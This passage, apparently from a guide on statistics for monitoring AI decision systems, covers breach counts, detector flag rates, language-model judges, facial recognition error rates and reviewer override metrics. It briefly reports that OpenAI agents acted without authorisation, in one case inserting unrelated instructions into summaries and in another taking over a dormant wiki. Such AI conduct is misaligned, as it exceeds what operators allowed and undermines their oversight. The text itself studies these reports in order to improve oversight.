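However, there can be a problem even when the monthly count is inside the limits. If the true average doubled to 12, the count would exceed 13 in only about a third of months. Patterns over several months can help detect such a change. Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures*, give the example of five points in a row that all rise or all fall. A single breach that ruins someone's finances needs investigating whatever the monthly total is.

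The square-root formula fails when breaches come in clusters, as with the 12 faulty letters. The counts then vary more than the formula allows, which statisticians call over-dispersion. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, warns that ignoring it could wrongly label many institutions as abnormal. The lender could chart causes instead of letters, or base the limits on how much its counts have varied. One common chart sets the limits at the average plus or minus 2.66 times the typical change from month to month. If that change is 2.7 breaches, the limits are again 0 and about 13. If clusters raise it to five, the upper limit rises to about 19.

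Hospitals have long reported figures over time without showing which changes could be due to chance. Schmidtke and colleagues examined the board papers of 30 randomly chosen NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. Of 589 charts on quality and safety, only 88 (15%) gave any indication of the role of chance, and only 14 of the 30 sets of papers contained a control chart. One line chart of readmissions drew attention to a peak in December. When the researchers redrew it with control limits, the peak fell within the range expected from chance, and an unusually low figure in May stood out more. A board that saw only the original chart could easily have investigated December instead of May.

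Traffic-light colours can add to the alarm. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, an interviewee complained that ordinary variation could trigger a red flag to the board and cause needless concern.

The NHS has tried to change this through a programme called Making Data Count. NHS England (2019) says its first guide, from 2018, exposed the limits of comparing two points in time and of traffic-light reports. The programme also trains data analysts and runs sessions of about 90 minutes for board members. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten hospitals that had the training with ten similar ones that hadn't. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals, and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others.

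*Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention* (Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) had less clear results. It randomly assigned 16 hospitals to have the training at once or later, and 15 took part. Among charts on quality and safety, the share of control charts rose by 29 percentage points in the hospitals with early training and by 30 points in the others. The researchers think the use of control charts may have been spreading across the country anyway. With so few hospitals, the trial also couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. Both evaluations counted charts in board papers, so neither shows whether boards made better decisions. The best evidence for that comes from two earlier randomised trials cited in the 2024 paper, in which using control charts reduced hospital infections and harmful events in surgery.

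The programme's summary dashboard uses one icon to show whether a figure has changed by more than chance would explain and another to show whether the process reliably meets its target. The lender could do the same. If its target is at most eight breaches a month, its current process is stable but will miss the target now and then. Investigating the month with nine breaches would probably reveal nothing useful. To meet the target reliably, the lender has to change something that affects every month.

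### Changes in detection and disclosure

The rise from four to nine breaches could also come from more checking. If auditors examined 200 cases in the first month and 450 in the second, the breach rate was 2% both times (4 / 200 and 9 / 450). If those cases were a random sample of the month's 10,000, the best estimate is about 200 breaches in each month, nearly all of them undiscovered. A chart of the breach rate is better here, with wider limits for smaller samples. With an average of 2%, the upper limit is about 5% for 200 cases and 4% for 450.

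A manager who looks only at the count might even cut back on auditing because it seems to make things worse.

Public counts of AI incidents depend on disclosure as well as detection. In September 2026 OpenAI published reports on six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and said it would publish more under a new framework. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A chart of these cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, although most of the behaviour happened in the spring or early summer. The first six cases show the same lag, with discovery dates from May to August listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

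The total also depends on what the company chooses to publish. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. The total might therefore leave out a familiar failure that happened a thousand times but include a new one that happened once. A single incident can also cover many failures. One of the six covered 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions.

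OpenAI said its reports were neither a complete list nor evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them. It also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but didn't disclose it, on the grounds that it wasn't a security incident. A company that looked less hard, or defined incidents more narrowly, could publish a lower number even if its agents misbehaved just as often. So 19 is a minimum for OpenAI, and it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's agents are safer or more dangerous than anyone else's.

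### When nobody finds a breach

A count of zero breaches is easy to over-interpret. Suppose the lender's auditors check 300 randomly chosen cases from the month's 10,000 and find no breach. If the true breach rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates it would be lower. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, which allows for up to about 100 breaches among the 10,000 cases.

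This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. To bring it down to 0.1%, or ten breaches a month, the lender would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no breaches. That much checking may be worthwhile for severe breaches but probably isn't for trivial ones. The dashboard can show the bound next to the zero, as in "0 found in 300 checked, up to about 100 possible".

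The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the auditors recognise every breach they see. If they checked only the files that were quickest to open, the bound doesn't apply to the rest. If they recognise only half of the breaches they see, the bound doubles to 2%, or about 200 cases a month.

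## Counting flagged and unflagged decisions

A decision can count as a breach only after someone examines it, and flags usually determine which decisions are examined. The lender's reviewers check every application, but its compliance team investigates only the flagged ones. The breach count therefore depends on how well the flags identify breaches, and so does anything the dashboard implies about unflagged decisions.

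### How flags arise

The simplest source of flags is a fixed rule. The lender's software could flag every refusal letter that gives no reason. Such a rule is easy to run and check, but it finds only the violations its writer thought of, so this one would miss a letter that gives a false reason.

A score threshold needs a model that rates each decision, say from 0 to 1, by how likely it is to violate a policy. The lender then flags every decision that scores above a cut-off such as 0.8. Anyone who can move the cut-off can change the number of flags without any change in the lending.

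An anomaly detector flags decisions that differ from the usual pattern, such as a refusal for someone with a high income and no debts. It can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it can't detect a mistake that has become routine. If a lender has always undercounted part-time income, refusals based on that mistake fit the usual pattern.

A language-model judge reads a decision, or the letter explaining it, and answers questions about whether it follows the policy. It can handle wording that a fixed rule can't, but its errors are harder to predict.

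Complaints come from the people affected, who may know things that aren't in the file. But applicants complain only if they suspect that something went wrong and think complaining is worth the trouble, and few of the lender's rejected applicants appealed.

These sources overlap. If a rule, a judge and a complaint all flag the same refusal, that makes three flags but one decision, so the lender should count flagged decisions rather than flags.

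### Rare violations and false flags

Some dashboards label every unflagged decision "compliant" or "aligned". Nobody has checked those decisions, so the data show only that a particular detector didn't flag them.

Suppose that 50 of the lender's 10,000 decisions violate its policy. Its detector flags 95% of violations (the catch rate) and 5% of the decisions that are fine (the false flag rate). On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 violations and 497.5 of the other 9,950 decisions. Only about 8.7% of those 545 flags mark actual violations.

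The lender's reviewers had the same difficulty with rare errors, but violations are even rarer here, with 199 compliant decisions for every violation. If 500 decisions violated the policy instead of 50, the same detector would flag 475 violations and 475 compliant decisions, so half of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose the lender's staff, tired of false flags, replace this detector with a less sensitive one:

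| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 70% |
| False flag rate | 5% | 1% |
| Average number of flags | 545 | 134.5 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8.7% | 26% |
| Unflagged decisions | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Missed violations | 2.5 | 15 |

If the dashboard labels unflagged decisions "compliant", it now shows compliance four percentage points higher, although the lender's decisions haven't changed and six times as many violations go unnoticed. It would show 100% compliance if the detector never flagged anything.

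The "compliant" figure also makes the lender look worse than it is. The true share of decisions without a violation is 99.5%, but the figure is lower with both detectors because most of the decisions they flag are fine.

The second detector may still be the better choice. If each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, the first detector's flags take about 182 hours a month and the second's about 45. Whether finding 12.5 more violations justifies the extra 137 hours depends on how much harm each violation does. A lender might accept missing those violations if each were a sentence left out of a letter, but not if each were illegal discrimination.

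### Correcting a flag rate

If the lender knows its detector's error rates, it can estimate the true violation rate without investigating every flag. The flag rate has two parts:

flag rate = catch rate × true rate + false flag rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flag rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

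For the first detector, this is (5.45% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), or 0.5%. For the second, it is (1.345% − 1%) / (70% − 1%), which is also 0.5%. The corrected rate therefore stayed the same when the lender switched detectors.

The formula is unreliable when violations are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the first detector's false flag rate is really 4.5% and the lender believes it is 5%, the true violation rate is about 1.05%, twice the estimate. If the lender uses 5.5% by mistake, the formula gives a negative rate. Even with the right error rates, the number of flags would vary by chance by about 43 either way from month to month, enough to move the estimate from 50 violations to almost none or nearly 100.

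The error rates are also hard to measure. The lender can run the detector on old cases that experts have labelled, but if those cases are more clear-cut than new ones, the catch rate will look too high. Where staff have time, investigating a random sample of the flags is better. If nine of 100 sampled flags are real violations, then about 49 of the 545 flags are too. The lender then only has to estimate how many violations the detector missed.

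### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition is a detector with unusually good published statistics. The software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity score for a pair of faces is above a threshold. An officer then compares the images and decides whether to approach the person.

*MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists figures for each of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition deployments in London from 6 January to 16 October. They add up to about 4.65 million faces scanned, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts. The force calculates its "false alert rate" by dividing false alerts by faces scanned, which gives about 0.0004%, or one in 274,000. Dividing by alerts instead gives about 0.6%, or one in 169.

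The rate per face describes the risk to a passer-by. The rate per alert tells an officer how far to trust the alert in front of her. Both are low here, but one can be low while the other is high. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months and got a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. That is a lower false alert rate per face than the Metropolitan Police's, even though every alert was wrong. (With one alert, of course, the percentage means very little.)

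The choice of denominator has caused public confusion before. An independent University of Essex report on six early Metropolitan Police trials found that 81% of the people flagged were false matches, while the force put its error rate at about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. Both figures could be true because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. In 2026 only about one face in 1,600 set off an alert. If the software had wrongly flagged one face in 1,000 that year, it would have produced about 4,650 false alerts, far more than the number of true ones.

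The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site SE Londoner.

#### What happened after the alerts

The fullest account of false alerts covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system scanned more than three million faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Ten people set off false alerts. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers didn't stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

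The human check worked in the sense that no false alert led to an arrest, but a stop can do harm without one. In February 2024, before that period began, officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match and held him for 30 minutes, SE Londoner reports. He described the experience as "intimidating" and "aggressive" in BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

A true alert doesn't always reveal a violation either. In the 2026 rows, about half of the alerts led to an arrest, and most of the rest ended in no action. The watchlist includes people under court-imposed restrictions, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes one such stop, after which officers let the man go. Similarly, a lender's detector can correctly flag an unusual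 refusal that turns out to be justified.

The "true" label is also reliable only if someone checked the match. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says its observers saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and that police sometimes still recorded these matches as true. The 2026 record lists about 50 unconfirmed true alerts in a separate column. Even if all of them were false, the false share of alerts would rise only to about 2.3%.

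The record contains some errors. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, it lists one false alert among 12,308 faces but gives the false alert rate as 0.00008%. The correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher. Seven alerts in Bromley led to four arrests but are listed as neither true nor false. These errors barely affect the totals, but they are a reason to publish the counts behind a percentage, so that readers can recalculate it.

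None of these figures shows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The true positive identification rate, the facial recognition equivalent of the catch rate, measures this. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser (2026) uses it in a test of a different company's software. Measuring it requires knowing who walked past, which testers can arrange by using volunteers whose photographs are on a test watchlist, but nobody has that information in a street deployment.

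#### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people who set off false alerts in 2024–25 were Black. BBC News reports that Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing", while the police said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard. If the crowd matched London's population, which was 13.5% Black in the 2021 census, the probability would be a few in a million. The actual share was probably somewhere in between, because police choose many sites for their crime rates, and the people there may not resemble London as a whole. It is hard to establish afterwards, since the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't set off an alert. The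 make-up of the watchlist probably matters too, because software more easily confuses people who look alike.

Ten cases are therefore too few to measure any bias or rule it out. "Not statistically significant" means only that chance remains a plausible explanation. With so few cases, chance would remain plausible even if the software were moderately biased.

A controlled test can give better evidence of bias because the testers know who took part. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software and found significantly more false matches for Black people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, but no significant imbalance at 0.6 or above. Professor Pete Fussey argues that the sample was too small to support the claim of no bias at the higher settings, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The Minderoo Centre for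 Technology and Democracy notes that the force's trials from 2016 to 2019 used 0.55, which is lower than the thresholds where the test found an imbalance. Every deployment in the 2026 record used 0.64.

Knowing the ethnicity of the 17 people in the 2026 record who set off false alerts would help, because adding them to the earlier ten would nearly triple the sample. The record doesn't include it, and the force had not published a 2026 annual report when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* appeared in November. The government also plans to require evidence from independent testing that the technology doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race.

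### Language models as judges

Facial recognition has a fairly clear right answer, since a passer-by either is or isn't the person on the watchlist. Language-model judges often assess vaguer questions, such as whether a refusal letter explains the decision clearly enough.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents software that uses language models to judge whether other models' answers comply with the AI Act, data protection law and similar rules. To test these judges, Dussert prepared 49 pairs of prompts and answers, each about transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation, or hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. The judge answers four yes-or-no questions about each pair, such as whether the answer states its limitations where they matter. Its score is the share of questions on which it matches an answer key based on sources such as decisions by the French data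 protection authority.

Dussert tested four small models, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and put the questions in three different orders. The models' average scores were 51.5%, 60.2%, 66.3% and 69.1%, where random guessing would score about 50%. None reached the 70% that Dussert had set as the standard for a reliable judge. The order of the questions also made a large difference, and one new order cut the best judge's score on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

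Some of the errors are particularly bad for a compliance dashboard. In an early version of the test, the judges tended to answer "compliant" whatever they had read. Sometimes a judge correctly described the violation in its reason and still marked the answer as compliant. The lowest-scoring judge gave reasons that matched its marks in 92.7% of cases, so a manager who read them might easily find that judge convincing.

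#### Combining judges

In normal use, Dussert's software assigns each subject to one judge and combines the judges' marks into a weighted average. It also sets a minimum mark for each subject.

Averaging all four judges on every subject gave 61.8%, almost exactly the mean of their separate scores. Assigning each subject to its best judge gave 72.6%, 3.5 percentage points more than the best single judge. This is weak evidence for specialisation, because Dussert chose the best judges with the same 49 cases that produced the 72.6%. Some probably did well on a subject by luck, so the panel would probably score lower on new cases. Each subject has only nine or ten cases, and Dussert puts the margin of error for a single subject at up to about 30 points either way.

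Larger models may well do better. Dussert used models that run on a laptop, so that no data has to leave the organisation. A lender with the same constraint would have to use its own letters and policies to test whichever model it could run.

#### Why agreement isn't accuracy

The software can also have all the judges mark the same answer. If their marks differ by more than a set amount, it refers the answer to a person. Otherwise, it treats the result as reliable without human review. Referring disagreements is sensible because they can point to borderline cases, but relying on agreement is risky because the judges can agree and all be wrong. Dussert recognises that consistency doesn't make a judge useful, since one that marks everything as compliant is perfectly consistent.

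Suppose the lender uses two judges, each of which misses 40% of the lender's 50 violations. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 16% of the violations, or eight, get past both judges. If they make the same mistakes, 20 get past both, and the judges agree on every case. The second pair looks better on a chart of agreement but finds fewer violations. Models that learned from similar data may well share mistakes, so the lender can't assume their mistakes are independent.

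Even the share of correct answers can mislead when violations are rare. If 50 of 10,000 decisions are violations, a judge that marks every decision as compliant is right 99.5% of the time but catches no violations. The lender needs to measure the catch rate and the false flag rate separately, and it needs enough known violations to measure the catch rate well. If a judge catches nine out of ten test violations, its true catch rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%.

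### What to show beside a flag rate

A dashboard should show at least four things alongside a flag rate: the detector's version, its threshold, the share of flags that investigators confirmed, and the result of checking a random sample of unflagged cases. The version and threshold help readers tell whether the rate changed because the detector did. The confirmed share shows how much of the investigators' time goes on false flags, and it should be reported with the number of flags still open, as for breaches.

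The sample is the only one of the four that gives information about missed violations. It is mainly useful for revealing a large failure. If the detector misses every violation of one type, and 200 of them are among the unflagged decisions, a sample of 300 will contain about six, and the chance of finding none is roughly 0.2%. The same method works for recommendations that reviewers accepted.

Sampling is much less useful for detecting small differences in the number of missed violations. With 2.5 or even 15 missed violations among nearly 10,000 decisions, a sample of 300 will usually contain none. By the rule of three, used earlier for the breach count, finding none still leaves an upper limit of almost 100. If the lender combines samples of 300 cases a month for a year and finds no violations, the limit falls to about eight a month, as long as the detector and threshold stayed the same.

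The lender can also check a larger share of the unflagged decisions that scored just below the threshold, but it must then weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose 500 of its 9,455 unflagged decisions scored just below the threshold. It checks 100 of these and finds four violations, then checks 200 of the other 8,955 and finds none. The best estimate is 20 missed violations, all in the first group. Treating the 300 checked decisions as one random sample would give an estimate of 126.

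If the lender switched detectors at the end of May, its display could look like this:

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Detector version | 1 | 2 |
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Flagged decisions | 545 of 10,000 | 135 of 10,000 |
| Confirmed violations | 48 (9% of flags) | 35 (26% of flags) |
| Flags still open | 0 | 0 |
| Random sample of unflagged decisions | 0 violations in 300 | 0 violations in 300 |
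| Missed violations | Unknown, up to about 95 | Unknown, up to about 99 |

Confirmed violations fell from 48 to 35, but the detector's new version and threshold may explain the drop. Before concluding that lending improved, the lender could test this by running the old detector on June's decisions as well.

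## Counting how often people intervene

Intervention metrics count what people do after a decision is flagged as one that may need attention. The usual ones are the override rate, review time, escalations, pauses and shutdowns. Most are easy to get from a log, but they all measure activity, so the same value can be a good or a bad sign.

### The same override rate in a better month

In the lender's second month, the AI again makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 500 wrong. The reviewers again override 400 recommendations, but this time 380 of those were wrong and only 20 were right.

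| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 200 | 380 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 200 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 76% |
| False override rate | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Override precision | 50% | 95% |
| Errors left after review | 500 | 140 |

Reviewers missed 120 of the 140 errors and introduced the other 20. In the first month, review didn't reduce the number of errors. In the second, it removed 72% of them, although the override rate stayed the same.

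The reason is that three quantities determine the override rate:

override rate = detection rate × share of recommendations that are wrong + false override rate × share that are right

In the first month this is 40% × 5% + 2.1% × 95%, or 2% + 2%. In the second it is 76% × 5% + 0.2% × 95%, or 3.8% + 0.2%. Someone who knows only the 4% total can't calculate the two parts.

The formula also shows that no override rate is right for every system. Perfect reviewers would override every wrong recommendation and no right one, so their override rate would equal the AI's error rate. That is 5% at the lender now, but it would be 0.5% if the supplier cut the errors to 50 a month. A sensible target would have to change whenever the model or the mix of applicants changed. To set it, the lender would have to test how often the AI is wrong, and the same tests would let it estimate the detection rate, which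 is a better metric to track.

Setting a target for the override rate can also do harm. Suppose that in the second month a manager tells the reviewers to reach a 5% override rate, and they do so by overriding another 100 recommendations more or less at random. Only about one in 80 of the recommendations they had accepted was wrong, so they correct one more error and introduce 99. The dashboard shows that they met their target, but the errors left after review rise from 140 to about 240.

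### Testing two rules of thumb

A very high approval rate can mean that most requests are safe, although it is commonly taken to mean that people aren't paying attention. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. But if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99.9%. Anthropic itself expects most of the commands to be safe, so careful users could also have produced the 97%.

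The company has better evidence than the approval rate for its claim about reflexive clicking. It paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

The other rule, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is to track whether people disagree with an AI agent less over time, and whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as often. Either change could mean that reviewers are paying less attention. But at the lender, a better model that makes 200 errors instead of 500 would reduce the override rate from 4% to about 2.9% even if the reviewers were just as attentive. Review time can also fall because people have learned where to look on the screen.

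Trends in the override rate are still more informative than its level, provided that the lender compares similar periods. If the rate halved while the model version, the policy and the mix of applications stayed the same, the reviewers' behavior probably changed, not the AI's quality. They may have stopped checking, or they may have stopped making false overrides.

### Denominators and opposite explanations

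The other activity figures have the same problem, and some of them also lack an obvious denominator.

| Figure | Denominator | What moves it | A low value may mean | A high value may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recommendations reviewed | The AI's error rate, the mix of cases, the effort an override takes | The AI is good, or reviewers accept whatever they see | Reviewers catch many errors, or they distrust a good AI |
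| Review time | Reviews completed | Difficulty of cases, screen design, staffing, time targets | Reviewers are experienced, or they don't read the files | Reviewers are careful, or the software is slow |
| Escalation rate | Cases reviewed | Rules on who may decide what, how fast senior staff answer | Reviewers can handle their cases, or asking gets them into trouble | Reviewers recognise hard cases, or they avoid responsibility |
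| Pauses | Occasions that met the conditions for a pause | Alarm thresholds, who has the authority to pause | The staff ignore alarms, or they correctly dismiss false ones | The staff act promptly, or they stop the system without checking the alarm |
| Shutdowns | Confirmed serious failures | The cost of working without the AI, who has to agree | The staff found a safer remedy, or they had no workable fallback | The staff act decisively, or they can't repair faults any other way |

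The number of escalations is more useful when shown with their outcomes. Suppose the lender's reviewers escalate 200 cases in a month, each with a provisional decision. If senior staff change 80 of those decisions, the reviewers are good at spotting cases they would otherwise get wrong. If senior staff change only four, the reviewers may be escalating cases they could decide themselves, or the senior staff may be approving whatever reaches them. Waiting time also matters, because reviewers will learn not to escalate cases if an answer takes four days and the lender promises applicants a decision in two.

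Pauses are so rare that a raw count means little. Suppose the lender's policy is to pause the model whenever its refusal rate moves by more than five percentage points in a day. If that happened three times last year and staff paused the model only once, the dashboard should show one pause out of three required, so that a manager knows to ask about the other two. It should also show how long staff took to pause the model. The lender makes about 500 decisions per working day, so a pause that comes two working days late lets through about 1,000 decisions from a model that may be faulty. The dashboard should count pauses for planned maintenance separately.

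Most organisations will rarely or never shut down a system, and a count of zero shutdowns doesn't show that they could. They can learn more from a drill in which someone switches the model off on a quiet morning and times how long staff take to start deciding applications without it. A drill would also expose a stop button that doesn't work, one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

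### A low override rate in Polish job centres

Clerks in Polish job centres overrode just under one in 100 of the profiling algorithm's results, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. One would expect the same override rate if the algorithm put 99% of job seekers in the right category, so the rate alone doesn't show that the algorithm was accurate.

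The EDPS notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear that its recommendation will turn out to be right. That fear makes sense, because a clerk is easier to blame for a wrong override than for accepting a bad recommendation, which looks like the computer's mistake.

Other evidence also suggests that the clerks weren't simply satisfied. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Profiling could be useless even when it put people in the correct category, because job centres often had little to offer the group with the most serious difficulties. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system could lead to discrimination, with single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents more likely to end up in that group. Clerks overrode fewer than 1% of results, so they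 can't have corrected much of this.

Offices also differed widely in ways the national figure didn't show. In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. An average override rate of 1% could mean that every office overrode one result in 100, or that a tenth of the offices overrode one in ten and the rest overrode none.

Some interventions may not have counted as overrides. Clerks had to match job seekers' open answers to fixed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work, and the algorithm used these choices. AlgorithmWatch mentions that staff might sometimes adjust a decision to fit what the job seeker expected. If they did this by choosing a different option, the statistics would count them as having accepted the algorithm's result.

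The lender can easily check a low override rate by asking reviewers, anonymously, when they last accepted an AI recommendation they disagreed with, and why. If several say that overriding means explaining themselves to a manager, the lender has found a problem that doesn't appear in the log.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Unlike the override rate, review time can show that nobody read the file, since a very short review leaves too little time to read it.

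In the best-known case, the investigative news organisation ProPublica used internal documents to report that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. Cigna's software compared treatments with diagnoses, and doctors could reject the mismatches without opening the patient's file.

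The average of about a second per claim may combine large batches with a smaller number of slower decisions, so it doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long. A former Cigna doctor said that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 claims at a time, or 0.2 seconds per claim, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna responded that the story was "riddled with factual errors" and that the software is a simple process for paying doctors faster. It also said that patients aren't denied care because the review happens only after treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. When the public broadcaster OPB interviewed the reporter Maya Miller, the interviewer raised Cigna's claims that automation gives doctors more time for complex reviews and that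 a denial shouldn't cost patients extra if they use in-network doctors. Miller agreed that the software approves some claims automatically, but said the story was about the large batch it denies.

Cigna's points concern what the process is for and who bears the cost of a denial, not how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who hasn't opened the file adds nothing when the matching rule is right and will rarely notice when it is wrong, so the doctor's approval isn't effective oversight. The 1.2-second figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, however, and a good rule could have produced few errors without any review.

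Review time is also a common productivity target, so a low value can count as a success. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and four and a half for hospital discharge decisions, according to a ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance. A former Cigna medical director recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do these cases well in four minutes.

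Review time is more useful if the lender compares it with the shortest time a check could take. If opening a file and reading the income page takes at least 40 seconds, the dashboard can show how many decisions took less. Suppose 1,200 of the 10,000 did. In those cases the reviewer almost certainly didn't check the applicant's income. The other 8,800 decisions may not have been careful either, because a file can stay open while nobody reads it.

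It also helps to show the time available per case, because a manager can then spot a shortage before it affects overrides. If the lender's 20 reviewers each have 40 hours a month for reviews, they have 800 hours for 10,000 cases, or 4.8 minutes per case. If applications double but staffing stays the same, that falls to 2.4 minutes.

### High override rates in hospitals

When hospital software warns about a risky prescription, doctors often override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. Their override rate is many times higher than the lender's, but the two rates have different denominators. The hospital software warns only when it detects a possible risk, while the lender's AI makes a recommendation on every application.

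A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are disregarding safety. Slight and colleagues counted 24,849 warnings about drug interactions over three years, and prescribers overrode about 60% of them. When the researchers checked 496 of the overrides against patients' charts, they judged 338 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 were concerning because some exposed patients to sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

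If the same share held for all overrides, prescribers would have overridden about 41 of every 100 warnings rightly and about 19 wrongly. (The true split may differ, because the sample came from the prescribers who overrode most often.) By this estimate, perfect prescribers would have overridden at least 41% of warnings. A hospital that limited overrides to 20% of warnings would have been telling its doctors to follow many warnings that experts thought they should override. It would do better to remove the warnings that doctors rightly override most often, which would also make the dangerous overrides easier to find.

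Inattention lowers the override rate at the lender, because a tired reviewer accepts the recommendation, but raises it for medical warnings, because a tired doctor clicks past them. An organisation that runs both kinds of system therefore can't use the same colour, green or red, to mark a high rate for both.

### How workload and habit affect reviewers

Careless review may depend more on the type of work than on the amount, although it is often blamed on too much work. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. The clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more reminders in the same visit, and when more of their reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Their responses to newly introduced reminders did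 not decline over time, although a decline would be expected if people simply got used to them. The study was observational, so it can't prove that repetition caused the change, but it suggests that cutting useless alerts may help more than cutting caseloads.

Testers in Anthropic's study did refuse dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. They were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which gave it a reason to stress how badly people do.

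Habits can also form over longer periods. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his research, in which people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that helped them deliberate. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the tool later gave wrong guidance. He argues that time pressure and productivity targets encourage the same habit, because questioning the system takes time and seldom seems worthwhile. If so, a lender could take months of faster reviews and fewer overrides as signs of success, until a faulty update exposed how little its reviewers were checking.

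Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that technical, psychological, social and normative factors can all contribute to automation bias and can interact. They also explain that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because showing that a reviewer relied too much on the AI requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows what that was.

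The lender can still look for warning signs in its log. If software assigns applications at random, the ones reviewers see at the end of the day are on average no easier than the morning ones, and the AI is no more accurate on them. Suppose reviewers override the AI in 6% of their first ten cases each day and 2% of their last ten. Tiredness or habit would explain the drop much better than the quality of the AI, so an applicant's result may depend on the time of day. Either rate could be closer to the right one, because the extra morning overrides could be mistakes.

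Random assignment also makes it possible to compare reviewers. If each reviewer handles 500 cases and the average override rate is 4%, chance alone would leave most reviewers with between about 11 and 29 overrides. A reviewer with three overrides and another with 60 are probably applying different standards.

### California's disengagement reports

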